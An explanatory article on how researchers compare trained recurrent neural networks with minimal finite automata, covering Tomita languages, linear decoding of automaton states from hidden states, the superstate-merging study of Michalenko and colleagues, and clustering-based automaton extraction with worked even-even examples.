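# Comparing recurrent networks with minimal automata to explain how they represent formal-language rules

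## Regular languages, minimal automata and recurrent networks

Recurrent neural networks and finite automata both read a string one symbol at a time and update an internal state after each symbol. A finite automaton has a small, fixed set of states, so a person can draw the whole machine as a diagram. A recurrent network's state is a vector of numbers, called its *hidden state*, and training determines how each symbol changes it. Researchers train these networks to tell which strings follow a given rule, then try to work out what the numbers represent. For regular languages, one class of such rules, they can construct the smallest automaton that does the same job and compare the network's hidden states with the automaton's states.

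### Strings, languages and automata

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, such as a and b. A string is a finite sequence of symbols, and the empty string, written ε, has length zero. A formal language is any set of strings, such as all strings of a's and b's with no two consecutive b's.

A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, answers yes or no to the question whether a string belongs to a language. The lecture notes of Moore (2019), *Automata, languages, and grammars*, define it by five parts:

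- a finite set of states;
- an alphabet;
- a start state;
- a set of accepting states;
- a transition function δ, which gives exactly one next state for each pair of a state and a symbol.

The machine begins in the start state, reads the string from left to right and uses δ to update its state after each symbol. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state and rejects it otherwise. It has no memory beyond its current state and cannot go back to earlier symbols. A language is *regular* if some DFA accepts all of its strings and no others. That DFA can have any finite number of states, but the number cannot grow with the length of the string.

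To recognize the language of strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's, an automaton needs to track only the two parities, which takes four states. Each state's name gives the parity of the a's and then of the b's, with E for even and O for odd.

| State | After reading a | After reading b | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EE (start) | OE | EO | yes |
| OE | EE | OO | no |
| EO | OO | EE | no |
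| OO | EO | OE | no |

The machine can be drawn as a square, with EE and OE along the top and EO and OO along the bottom. Reading an a moves the machine horizontally, and reading a b moves it vertically. On abba, the machine passes through OE, OO and OE and ends in EE, so it accepts the string. On aba, it ends in EO and rejects the string.

This language is the fifth of seven that Masaru Tomita published in 1982. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) describes the seven as a standard benchmark for extracting automata from networks and defines them as follows. The last column gives the number of states in the smallest DFA for each language.

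| Tomita language | Strings it contains | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a*` (only a's) | 2 |
| 2 | `(ab)*` (ab repeated) | 3 |
| 3 | an odd run of a's is always followed by an even run of b's | 5 |
| 4 | no aaa anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | even number of a's and even number of b's | 4 |
| 6 | numbers of a's and b's equal modulo 3 | 3 |
| 7 | `b*a*b*a*` (at most four blocks, in that order) | 5 |

These counts include a dead state (one from which no continuation leads to acceptance) wherever the language needs one, but conventions differ. Merrill and Tsilivis send a failed string to a special "undefined" state outside the state set, so they draw language 2 with two states. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) gives a range of three to six states for the seven languages, although language 1 needs only two, one for strings of a's and one for all other strings.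 A difference of one state between two papers can therefore reflect only how they count states.

Not every language has a DFA. The Dyck languages, for example, consist of strings of correctly nested brackets of one or more types. To recognize these strings, a machine must track how many brackets are still open, and that number has no limit. A DFA has a fixed number of states, so it will eventually be in the same state at two different depths. It can handle nesting only up to some fixed depth, so a Dyck language of unlimited depth has no finite reference machine.

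### Why the smallest automaton is unique

Many DFAs can recognize the same regular language. The Myhill–Nerode theorem of 1957 characterizes the smallest one, called the *minimal DFA*. Two prefixes u and v are *equivalent* for a language L if, for every continuation w, the string uw belongs to L exactly when vw does. This relation sorts all strings into classes. By the theorem, L is regular if and only if there are finitely many classes, and its minimal DFA has exactly one state per class.

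Moore's proof first shows that a DFA recognizing L needs at least as many states as there are classes. If prefixes u and v lead the DFA to the same state, any continuation gives the same result after either one, so u and v are equivalent. Prefixes from different classes therefore need different states. The proof then constructs a DFA whose states are the classes. It starts in the class of ε, moves from the class of u to the class of ua on reading a, and accepts in the classes whose members belong to L. The moves are well defined because adding the same symbol to two equivalent prefixes leaves them equivalent. This DFA recognizes L with the fewest states possible.

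In the even-even language, the prefixes a and bab both lead to OE. A continuation completes either prefix to a string in the language exactly when it has an odd number of a's and an even number of b's. The prefixes a and b belong to different classes because appending an a gives aa, which is in the language, and ba, which is not. The continuations ε, a and b are enough to distinguish all four states. Of these, only ε leads to acceptance from EE, only a from OE, only b from EO, and none from OO.

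The states OE, EO and OO all reject, so a label for whether the finished string belongs to the language distinguishes EE from the other three but not those three from each other. The rejecting states differ only in which continuations lead to acceptance. A network trained on such labels has to learn those differences indirectly, from longer strings.

The same argument shows that the minimal DFA is unique. If two DFAs recognize L and each has as many states as there are classes, then each state in either machine is reached by exactly the prefixes of one class. We can pair the states that correspond to the same class, and their transitions agree because both machines go from the class of u to the class of ua. The two machines therefore differ only in the names of their states. Because the language alone determines the minimal DFA, that DFA can serve as an *oracle*, a reference known in advance.

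Larger DFAs for the same language make additional distinctions. For example, a machine that counts a's modulo four and b's modulo two recognizes the even-even language with eight states, but it separates aa from ε, which the language does not require. Moore pointed out that each class of such a machine lies within one of the oracle's classes. Every correct recognizer must make the oracle's distinctions, and it may make more.

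### A recurrent network as a transition system

The simplest recurrent network in common use is the Elman network. It updates its hidden state h with the rule

h(t+1) = tanh(U h(t) + V x(t+1))

where x(t+1) is a vector that stands for the next symbol, U and V are weight matrices that training adjusts, and tanh squashes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. With two symbols, a can be the vector (1, 0) and b the vector (0, 1). After the last symbol an output layer turns the hidden state into a score, and the network accepts the string if the score passes a threshold.

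Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, define a recurrent network by the same five parts as a DFA: a set of hidden states, an alphabet, a transition function, an initial state and a set of accepting hidden states. The difference is that the hidden states form a continuous space, where two states can be near each other or far apart, whereas two states of a DFA are either the same or different.

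A small hand-made network shows what this changes. Let it have two hidden numbers, p and q, which both start at 1.

- On reading a, p becomes tanh(−2p) and q becomes tanh(2q).
- On reading b, p becomes tanh(2p) and q becomes tanh(−2q).

Each a flips the sign of p and each b flips the sign of q, so the two signs track the two parities. The network accepts when p + q exceeds 1, which happens only when both are positive, and it recognizes the even-even language without error. The values of (p, q) are (1, 1) after ε, about (0.959, 0.959) after aa and about (0.958, 0.958) after abba, although all three prefixes belong to the oracle state EE. An oracle state therefore corresponds to a region of the hidden space, and somebody has to decide where that region ends. In this network, the signs of p and q determine the boundaries. In a trained network, nobody chose p and q, and the same information may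 be spread over a hundred numbers.

Four types of network recur in this literature:

- The *simple* or *Elman* network uses the update above.
- The *LSTM* (long short-term memory) adds a separate memory cell, with gates that control what enters, stays in and leaves it.
- The *GRU* (gated recurrent unit) uses gates too, but has no separate cell.
- The *second-order* network multiplies hidden values by input values, with a weight for each combination.

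The second-order update, as Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, use it, is

hᵢ(t+1) = g( Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ hⱼ(t) xₖ(t) )

where x(t) is the symbol being read and g is a squashing function. Each symbol in effect selects its own weight matrix, just as each symbol in a DFA selects its own column of the transition table. The hand-made network above is of this kind, with tanh for g.

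An Elman network uses the same matrix U for every symbol, which can force it to use extra states. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, shows how to turn a probabilistic automaton into an Elman network. A DFA is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. The construction first splits each state according to the symbol that led into it. For the even-even language, this produces eight states, while the oracle has four. A network that recognizes the language perfectly can therefore make more distinctions than the oracle because of its architecture.

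How suitable a finite automaton is as a comparison depends on the network. With unlimited precision and computation time, recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, but Merrill and Tsilivis consider that setting remote from the networks people train. They summarize theory and experiments which suggest that simple recurrent networks and GRUs behave like finite-state machines, while LSTMs can also count.

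### From extracting a machine to comparing with a known one

Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky studied finite automata in 1956 partly as models of neural networks. Serious work on trained networks began with *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks* (Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland, 1989). They trained an Elman network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in 60,000 random strings from a small grammar. When they tested it on 70,000 random strings, of which 0.3% were grammatical, it accepted all the grammatical strings and rejected all the others.

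They also grouped the hidden states by similarity, and the groups matched the nodes of the grammar. Within each group, the states formed subgroups according to the path that had led to the node. The study, the first to find an automaton inside a recurrent network, also found that a network with more hidden units than the task required could pass the same tests even when its hidden states did not clearly mark out the nodes.

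The next step was to extract a complete automaton. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks* (1991), Giles, Miller and colleagues trained second-order networks to accept or reject whole strings from a randomly generated ten-state DFA that they had not looked at. Three of four training runs converged. The researchers divided the hidden space into cells, treated the occupied cells as states, and minimized the resulting automaton. The ten-state machine they settled on matched the original DFA. It was more accurate than the network it came from, because the networks made errors, usually on fewer than 1% of the 65,535 strings up to length 15. Watrous and Kuhn also extracted automata from second-order networks at about the same time, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*. Giles, Miller and colleagues followed with a journal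 paper, *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (1992).

Omlin and Giles then asked how good the extracted rules are. Different settings of the extraction procedure yield different DFAs from the same network, and several may fit all the training strings, so they proposed a rule for choosing among them. They also found that networks with eight hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 strings, misclassified 0.84% of strings up to length 15 but 4.61% of random strings of length 100. They attributed this to internal states that become less stable as the string gets longer. In a companion paper, *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), they did the reverse, building known automata into second-order networks.

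Some researchers had reservations about the program. In *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Blair and Pollack (1995) pointed out that second-order networks can also induce non-regular languages, in which case no finite automaton is equivalent to the network. A 1996 proof by Mike Casey supports the program. According to the summary in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (Ginn, Palmer and Hulden, 2026), Casey proved that a network that robustly learns a regular language must organize its state space to correspond with the target automaton.

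In all the extraction work, researchers extract an automaton from the network and compare it with the true one afterwards, if at all. Michalenko and colleagues instead started with the minimal DFA and looked for its states in the hidden vectors. More recently, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, evaluating automata extracted from thousands of networks against the known ones.

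### Same strings, same distinctions, same use

A comparison with the oracle can address three separate questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

Two DFAs with m and n states accept the same strings if they agree on every string shorter than m × n, so their equivalence can be checked with a finite number of comparisons. No such bound exists for trained networks. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network of a certain common type, whether it accepts any string at all. It follows that no general test can decide whether such a network agrees exactly with a DFA, because comparing the network with a one-state DFA that rejects everything would reveal whether it accepts any string. In practice researchers sample strings, and the result can depend heavily on which strings they choose, as Omlin and Giles showed when they measured a drop in accuracy on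 long strings.

A network that makes no errors must give different vectors to prefixes from different classes, because if two prefixes leave it with exactly the same vector, it will treat every continuation of them alike. This guarantee is weak. The two vectors may differ only very slightly, and the vectors for prefixes from a single class may be scattered across the space, as happened when Cleeremans and colleagues gave their network spare units. A network that does make errors may also merge classes. For example, one that tracks only the a's merges EE with EO, so it accepts b as well as the strings it should accept.

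A network can separate the oracle's states without using those distinctions. Suppose two copies of the hand-made network run side by side, with only the first connected to the output. The second copy still contains all four oracle states, perfectly separated, but overwriting its numbers changes none of the network's answers.

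## Reading the oracle's states from a network's hidden states

In the hand-made network, the signs of two numbers give the oracle state. A trained network comes with no such key. To look for the oracle's states in it, researchers run the network and the oracle on the same strings, note which hidden state occurs with which oracle state, and fit a *decoder*, a classifier that predicts the oracle state from the hidden state. The steps are:

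1. Choose a regular language and construct its minimal DFA.
2. Generate strings that the DFA accepts and strings that it rejects.
3. Train the network to tell them apart.
4. Run the network and the DFA side by side on the same strings.
5. After each symbol, record the hidden state together with the oracle state.
6. Fit a decoder to some of these pairs and test it on the others.

In a 2019 study presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Michalenko and colleagues applied this procedure to about 500 languages. They concluded that hidden states correspond better to groups of oracle states than to single oracle states. That conclusion depends on how they did each step.

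### Choosing languages and generating strings

Michalenko and colleagues generated random regular expressions (patterns such as `(ab)*`) and built the minimal DFA for each, the largest of which had 14 states. The closest earlier study they cite, by Tiño, Horne and Giles in 1998, covered a few languages whose automata had two or three states.

For some languages, the oracle's states are easy to decode from almost any network. In Tomita language 4 (no aaa anywhere), the state depends only on the last two symbols until aaa appears. Even an untrained recurrent network usually keeps some trace of those symbols, so a decoder could do fairly well on a network that has learned nothing. In the even-even language, the most recent symbols are not enough to determine the state, because changing the first symbol of a string changes the state at every later step.

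A simple way to generate accepted strings is to take a random walk through the DFA that may stop whenever it is in an accepting state. Such walks tend to stop early and produce mostly short strings. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) avoid this by first picking a length uniformly from those the language allows, then sampling a walk of exactly that length.

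Rejected strings are harder to choose well. Of the 1,024 strings of length ten over a and b, only ababababab belongs to `(ab)*`, so a random string is almost certain to be a valid negative example, but it is also likely to be a very easy one. A network can reject fifteen sixteenths of the random strings by checking whether they begin with abab, without tracking anything after the fourth symbol.

The usual remedy is to add near misses. Butoi and colleagues generate half of their candidate negatives at random and make the other half by editing accepted strings, usually by inserting, deleting or replacing only a few symbols. They then check each candidate against the DFA, because an edited string can still belong to the language.

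Testing a network on strings that are almost in the language can reveal failures that random strings would not. In one of Butoi and colleagues' languages, each string is a series of moves around a cycle of five positions, followed by a digit for the final position. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs reached at best 93% accuracy on it. The strings they got most badly wrong had the right format but the wrong digit. To reject those strings, a network has to keep track of the position, which is the same information one would try to decode from its hidden states.

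Michalenko and colleagues made negative examples by rearranging accepted strings. They either swapped pairs of characters until the string left the language or shuffled all the characters and kept the result if the DFA rejected it. Neither method can produce negative examples for the even-even language or Tomita languages 1 and 6, because membership in these languages depends only on the numbers of a's and b's, which rearranging does not change. For other languages, every negative example has the same length and the same symbols as some accepted string, so a network trained on this data is not trained to reject strings with one symbol missing or one too many.

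### Training and running the two machines together

A label for the whole string gives the network one bit of information per example, and only after the last symbol. Butoi and colleagues therefore also trained the network to predict, after each symbol of an accepted string, which symbols could come next and whether the string could end there. This extra task did not help consistently. In the even-even language, it would add little information about the states. Both a and b can always come next, and whether the string can end only distinguishes EE from the other states, which the accept-or-reject label already does.

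The amount of training also varies widely between studies. Michalenko and colleagues used 1,000 strings per language, half of them accepted, and required each network to reach a threshold accuracy. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) used 50,000 strings of up to 15 symbols and trained each network until it made no errors on separate validation strings for three consecutive passes through the data.

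The paired run itself is simple. Both machines start in their initial states and read the same symbol, and the researcher stores the two resulting states as a pair. For the hand-made network and the string abba, the run produces these pairs:

| Prefix read | Hidden state (p, q) | Oracle state |
|---|---|---|
| ε | (1, 1) | EE |
| a | (−0.964, 0.964) | OE |
| ab | (−0.959, −0.959) | OO |
| abb | (−0.958, 0.958) | OE |
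| abba | (0.958, 0.958) | EE |

The pairs cover every prefix, although the training labels may have covered only complete strings. Several details can still spoil the data:

- An LSTM also keeps information in its memory cell, so Muškardin and colleagues join the cell to the hidden state before decoding.
- In a DFA without a dead state, a prefix that has already failed has no oracle state, so researchers must either discard its pair or add a label for it.
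- Short prefixes recur in many strings, and the network gives the same vector each time. If the same pair is in both the training data and the test data, the decoder can score well by memorizing it. Splitting the data by whole strings reduces this problem, but strings in the two parts can still begin alike.

### Fitting and scoring a decoder

A linear decoder computes one score for each oracle state, a weighted sum of the hidden numbers plus a constant, and picks the state with the highest score. For the hand-made network, these four scores are enough:

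- EE: p + q
- OE: −p + q
- EO: p − q
- OO: −p − q

After ab, the hidden state is (−0.959, −0.959). The score for OO is then about 1.92, the score for EE is about −1.92 and the other two are zero, so the decoder correctly picks OO.

Nonlinear decoders can draw curved boundaries, so they can find states that a linear decoder would miss. But they can also compute a state that the network has not computed. If a hidden state only recorded the symbols read so far, a sufficiently flexible decoder could use that record to compute whether the numbers of a's and b's were odd or even. Success with a linear decoder is therefore better evidence that the network has already computed the oracle's state.

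Michalenko and colleagues score decoders in two ways. Let f be the decoder, D the set of test strings, and x(t) the symbol at position t of a string w. Let h(t) and q(t) be the network's hidden state and the oracle's state after that symbol. The notation 1[…] stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Decoding accuracy is the share of positions at which the decoder names the correct oracle state, averaged first within each string and then over strings:

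decoding accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ_w (1/|w|) Σₜ 1[ f(h(t)) = q(t) ]

Transitional accuracy replaces the true state with a prediction. It takes the state decoded one step earlier, applies the oracle's transition function δ, and checks whether the decoder names the resulting state:

transitional accuracy = (1/|D|) Σ_w (1/|w|) Σₜ 1[ f(h(t)) = δ(f(h(t−1)), x(t)) ]

In both sums, t runs from 1 to the length of w. Suppose a decoder reads abba and outputs EE instead of OO after ab, but makes no other mistake. Its decoding accuracy on this string is 3/4, but its transitional accuracy is 2/4 because the wrong state makes the transitions into and out of it wrong.

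A decoder can also do well on transitions while naming every state wrongly. If it always reverses the parity of the a's, giving OE for EE, EE for OE, OO for EO and EO for OO, its decoding accuracy is zero but its transitional accuracy is 100%, because the wrong states still follow the automaton's transitions.

High values of both measures can still mean very little when one state dominates. With random strings of length ten and the language `(ab)*`, each symbol has a one-in-two chance of sending a live string to the dead state, so the oracle is in that state at 90% of positions. A decoder that always predicts the dead state, without using the hidden states, has a decoding accuracy of 90%. Its transitional accuracy is 100%, because every transition from the dead state leads back to it. But for the even-even language, random strings of mixed lengths visit the four states about equally often,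 so always predicting the same state gives a decoding accuracy of about 25%.

One correction is the formula that Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, applies to reinforcement-learning agents:

recovery = (accuracy − majority share) / (1 − majority share)

The majority share is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. If the majority share is 90%, a decoder with 95% accuracy has eliminated only half of the errors that this constant answer makes. Rare states need a separate check, because misidentifying a state that occurs at 1% of positions lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. Averaging the accuracy over states instead of positions gives each state the same weight.

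### Merging oracle states into superstates

When a decoder keeps confusing two oracle states, the network may represent them as a single state. Michalenko and colleagues test this idea by merging oracle states into *superstates*. The *coarseness* of the resulting machine is the number of pairwise merges used to produce it from the oracle.

A merged machine is usually nondeterministic, which means that a symbol can lead from one state to several others. Such a machine accepts a string if at least one possible path ends in an accepting state. Joining EE and OE in the even-even oracle gives a machine with three states and a coarseness of one:

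| State | After reading a | After reading b | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {EE, OE} (start) | {EE, OE} | EO or OO | yes |
| EO | OO | {EE, OE} | no |
| OO | EO | {EE, OE} | no |

The superstate accepts because it contains EE. Reading an a keeps the machine in the superstate, since EE and OE lead to each other. Reading a b leads to EO or OO, depending on which of the two original states the machine was in, but merging them removed that information. From either one, the next b leads back to the superstate. The machine therefore accepts every string with an even number of b's, including a and abb, which the oracle rejects.

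Merging states can add accepted strings but never remove them, because every path through the original machine remains in the merged one. When the process ends, only one state is left, and the machine accepts every string.

To score a decoder for superstates, Michalenko and colleagues apply the merge to both the decoder's output and the oracle's state in each formula. If the merge combines EE and OE, a decoder that outputs EE when the oracle is in OE is wrong before the merge and right after it. The gain in decoding accuracy from a merge is therefore the share of positions at which the decoder mistook one of the two states for the other.

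Their algorithm for choosing merges is greedy:

1. Try every pair of current states and compute the decoding accuracy after merging it.
2. Keep the merge that gives the highest accuracy.
3. Repeat until only two states remain.

For an oracle with 14 states, the greedy search tries 454 merges in all. There are about 191 million ways to divide 14 states into groups, too many to check in practice, so the search may miss the best one.

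Accuracy rises as states are merged, so Michalenko and colleagues compare the greedy merges with random ones, using the area under each one's curve of accuracy against coarseness. To choose one machine for each network, they use the fewest merges that reach a set accuracy threshold.

Suppose a network tracks only the b's. A decoder cannot tell EE from OE or EO from OO, so its accuracy on random strings of mixed lengths is about 50%. The greedy algorithm merges one of those pairs and reaches 75%, then merges the other and reaches 100%. If the first merge is chosen at random, accuracy rises to 75% for two of the six possible pairs and stays at 50% for the other four, an average of about 58%.

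### What Michalenko and colleagues found

Michalenko and colleagues fitted two kinds of linear decoder (logistic regression and a linear support vector machine) and two kinds of nonlinear decoder (a support vector machine with curved boundaries and multilayer neural networks). They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the linear and nonlinear decoders. Accuracy on the original oracle states was generally not very high for any of them, and it fell as the number of oracle states grew.

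They concluded from this that linear decoders were sufficient and that the oracle's individual states were the wrong units for describing the networks. As further support, they trained a nonlinear decoder with more parameters than it needed, and it never fitted even its own training pairs without error.

Superstates worked better. A linear decoder reached 90% accuracy on test data after few merges relative to the size of the oracle, and greedy merging needed fewer steps than random merging. Transitional accuracy was also high at low coarseness. The sequence of the first few merges was consistent across networks with different numbers of hidden units, which is some evidence that the merges did not depend on one particular training run.

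In the language of simple email addresses, two oracle states both match a run of letters from a to d, but at different places in the address. The algorithm joined these two states within its first two merges, after which the decoder was accurate enough. Michalenko and colleagues suggest that the network had learned one representation for a run of these letters and used it wherever one occurred.

In the language of simple dates, which have a fixed length, the early merges joined states reached at the same position in the string. The hidden states seemed to reflect how far the network had read more than which characters it had seen. Michalenko and colleagues report these kinds of patterns in almost all the automata they tested.

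### Whether the networks really used superstates

A correct recognizer must make all of the oracle's distinctions, so a network that really had only superstates would make mistakes. Muškardin and colleagues similarly point out that sorting hidden states into fewer groups than the oracle has states cannot yield a correct automaton.

The first example in Michalenko and colleagues' paper shows the difficulty. Each string has an optional run of three or more digits from 4 to 6, then a 3, then one or more digits from 4 to 6. Two of the oracle's six states overlap in the paper's figure, and the paper describes both as matching a run of digits from 4 to 6.

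Only two of the six states stay in place during such a run, one before the 3 and one after it. The string 444 leads to the first and is not in the language, while 34 leads to the second and is in the language. A network that classifies both strings correctly must give them different hidden states. Its output layer normally separates accepted from rejected strings with a weighted sum and a threshold, and a linear decoder could use the same sum. The overlap therefore means either that the network makes errors or that the picture exaggerates the overlap. The picture came from t-SNE, which flattens many dimensions into two and can distort distances.

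The simplest explanation for the superstates may be that many networks had not fully learned their languages. Each network was trained on 500 accepted strings, even for oracles with as many as 14 states, and its rejected strings were all rearrangements of accepted ones. A network that tracks only the b's would give a perfect score for two superstates, but it would also wrongly accept every string with an odd number of a's and an even number of b's. The superstates would then reflect distinctions the network had failed to learn. If so, decoding accuracy would also fall for larger oracles, because they are harder to learn from the same number of strings.

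The random-merge baseline does not rule this out. An algorithm that picks the best pair to merge will beat random choice whenever the decoder confuses some pairs more than others, whatever the reason. The baseline shows that the confusions have a pattern, but they would also have one in a half-trained network.

High transitional accuracy is also weaker support than it seems. The merging algorithm uses only decoding accuracy, and Michalenko and colleagues acknowledge that transitions enter only indirectly, through the fitting of the decoder. Their formula for transitions applies the oracle's δ to the decoded *original* state and merges afterwards, so it doesn't test whether the superstate alone determines the next state. In the three-state machine above it does not, because {EE, OE} can lead to either EO or OO after a b. Merging also raises transitional accuracy automatically, up to 100% when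 a single state is left.

The decoder's failure to fit its own training pairs is more informative, but it also has more than one possible explanation. The network may give identical vectors to prefixes from different oracle states, in which case the network itself must make errors. Or the vectors may differ slightly, and the network uses a difference that the decoder didn't learn to detect. Telling these cases apart would require comparing decoding accuracy between networks that make errors and networks that make none.

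### Later results on linear decoding

Muškardin and colleagues came closer to that comparison. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs on 59 languages, including three Tomita languages and one pattern from Michalenko and colleagues. They kept the 1,350 of 1,416 networks that reached at least 80% accuracy on fresh strings. For each of these, they recorded about 10,000 different hidden states and tested whether a linear decoder could assign every one to its correct oracle state.

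Logistic regression succeeded for 1,235 networks, or 91%. Linear discriminant analysis, a linear method with stricter assumptions about the shape of each class, succeeded for 1,003, or 74%. Both methods succeeded for 88% of the GRUs. Simple networks with ReLU, an unbounded activation function, were the hardest to decode on average.

These results measure how well the decoders separate the recorded states, not how accurate they are on new strings. Overfitting is still unlikely to explain them, because each decoder had to fit thousands of vectors of at most a few hundred numbers each. In a further experiment, Muškardin and colleagues built networks directly from the oracles, added noise to the weights and trained the networks until they were fully accurate. Logistic regression then separated the states perfectly in 92 of 95 networks.

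They also followed networks during training. As accuracy rose, groups of similar hidden states mixed different oracle states less, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.96 for the three types of network. This is consistent with superstates being mostly a sign of incomplete learning.

This result is hard to compare directly with the 2019 one because Muškardin and colleagues used fifty times as many training strings, and 25 of their 59 languages came from Moore machines, which output a symbol in every state and so can give the network more information about its current state than a yes-or-no label does. Still, most of their networks kept all the oracle's states apart, and a linear decoder could identify them. The 2019 finding that linear decoders suffice has held up better than the finding that networks need superstates.

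Linear decoding has also worked outside plain string recognition. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026), a linear classifier recovered the automaton state from a predictor network's hidden state with about 99.6% accuracy on two tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. On a task based on the non-regular language aⁿbⁿ (some number of a's followed by the same number of b's), accuracy averaged 94.1%, with a spread of 10.3 points.

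The linear pattern has at least one clear exception. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to read up to nine symbols and repeat them. Networks with 512 or 1,024 hidden units used a separate set of directions for each position, so a linear method could find the symbol stored there. Networks with 48 or 64 units stored the symbols in overlapping directions at different scales, so the size of each contribution showed which position it belonged to.

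Csordás and colleagues replaced one stored symbol with another and checked how the network's output changed. Their networks with 48 and 64 units repeated 95% and 97% of the sequences correctly. In these networks, replacements based on separate linear directions almost never worked, while those based on scale worked 83% and 87% of the time. A small recurrent network can therefore hold and use information that a search for separate linear directions does not find.

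## Extracting an automaton from a trained network

Extraction builds a DFA from the network's hidden states or its answers without using the oracle, whereas fitting a decoder requires an oracle state as the label for each hidden state in the training data. Researchers can then compare the extracted DFA with the oracle as a separate step. If the DFA agrees with the network but not with the oracle, the network has learned the wrong language. If the DFA disagrees with the network, the extraction has failed, and researchers can learn little about the network by comparing the DFA with the oracle.

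### From clusters to states

Clustering extraction assumes that hidden states lying close together play the same role, an assumption that John Kolen disputed because small differences can grow as the network reads on. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Run the trained network on many strings and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Group the recorded vectors into k clusters and treat each cluster as a state.
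3. Make the cluster that contains the initial hidden state the start state.
4. Mark a cluster as accepting if the network accepts most of the prefixes in it.
5. For each cluster and symbol, look at where the network goes from the vectors in that cluster, and keep the most common destination.
6. Minimize the resulting DFA.

Merrill and Tsilivis use this method as a baseline, with 20 clusters. Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, add a separate start state and apply the network's output layer to each cluster's center to decide whether the cluster accepts.

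The most common grouping method is k-means. It places k centers in the hidden space, assigns each hidden-state vector to the nearest center, moves each center to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A self-organizing map arranges its centers in a grid. When one center moves towards a vector, its neighbors on the grid move too, so nearby centers come to represent similar vectors.

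The majority vote in step 5 makes the machine deterministic, but it can hide a cluster that mixes oracle states. Suppose one cluster holds 60 vectors from the oracle state OE and 40 from EO. When the network reads a, the 60 move to EE and the 40 move to OO. The vote sends the whole cluster to EE, so the extracted DFA accepts ba, which the network rejects.

Omlin and Giles used a fixed grid instead of clusters. They divided the range of each hidden number into q equal intervals and followed the network from one sample vector per cell. This worked for their small networks, but d hidden numbers give q^d cells, which is already about 10¹⁵ with two intervals and 50 hidden numbers. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried the grid on modern networks with a limit of 500 seconds. Some of the resulting machines had over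 100,000 states. For networks with 500 hidden units per layer and ten-state oracles, the machines were so incomplete that no test string of length 50 had a full path through them.

Sometimes no grouping is necessary. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) treats every distinct hidden vector as a state and follows the network's transitions. The resulting machine is small only if many strings share exactly the same vector. In the hand-made network, even ε, aa and abba have different vectors.

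### Minimizing the extracted machine

Clustering often spreads one oracle state over several clusters. Suppose a network trained on the even-even language yields six clusters with these transitions:

| Cluster | After reading a | After reading b | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 3 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | no |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | no |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | no |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | no |

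Partition refinement finds which states accept exactly the same continuations. It starts with one group of accepting states and one of rejecting states, and splits a group whenever its members move to different groups on the same symbol.

- **Start.** The groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}.
- **Round 1.** Cluster 3 moves to an accepting state on a, cluster 4 does so on b, and clusters 5 and 6 do so on neither. The second group therefore splits into {3}, {4} and {5, 6}. Clusters 1 and 2 move to rejecting states on both symbols, so they stay together.
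- **Round 2.** Clusters 1 and 2 both move to 3 on a and to 4 on b. Clusters 5 and 6 both move to 4 on a and to 3 on b. No group splits, so the procedure stops.

Merging each group into one state gives the four-state oracle, with {1, 2} as EE, {3} as OE, {4} as EO and {5, 6} as OO. The procedure used only the extracted machine, not the oracle. In general, any states that cannot be reached from the start state must also be removed.

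Minimization never changes which strings a machine accepts, so it cannot fix a bad clustering. It also erases distinctions that the network may make, such as the one between clusters 5 and 6. A state count is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether it was taken before or after minimization.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Different oracle states share a cluster when there are too few clusters. If there are too many, each contains few vectors, and some transitions may never occur in the sample. The right number of clusters can be far larger than the number of oracle states.

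Hou and Zhou trained small networks to reject strings with three consecutive zeros, which is Tomita language 4 with a different alphabet. The minimal automaton for this language has four states. They increased the number of clusters, k, until the extracted machine classified 70% of strings correctly. This took an average of about 14 clusters for networks with a single gate, 32 for LSTMs and 72 for simple recurrent networks. Three of their five GRUs did not reach 70% with 200 clusters. The networks themselves made errors on this task, and Hou and Zhou attribute a further loss of accuracy to the majority vote, which discards rare transitions.

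Their extraction also depends on the target language, because they measured success by comparing the machine's answers with the correct ones. In their own test of k-means, Weiss and colleagues took the stricter approach of choosing k by agreement with the network, trying seven values from 1 to 31. For GRUs trained on languages with five-state oracles, the best machines agreed with the network on at least 99% of strings on average. For LSTMs on the same languages, average agreement ranged from 79% to 98%. Weiss and colleagues had no explanation for the difference.

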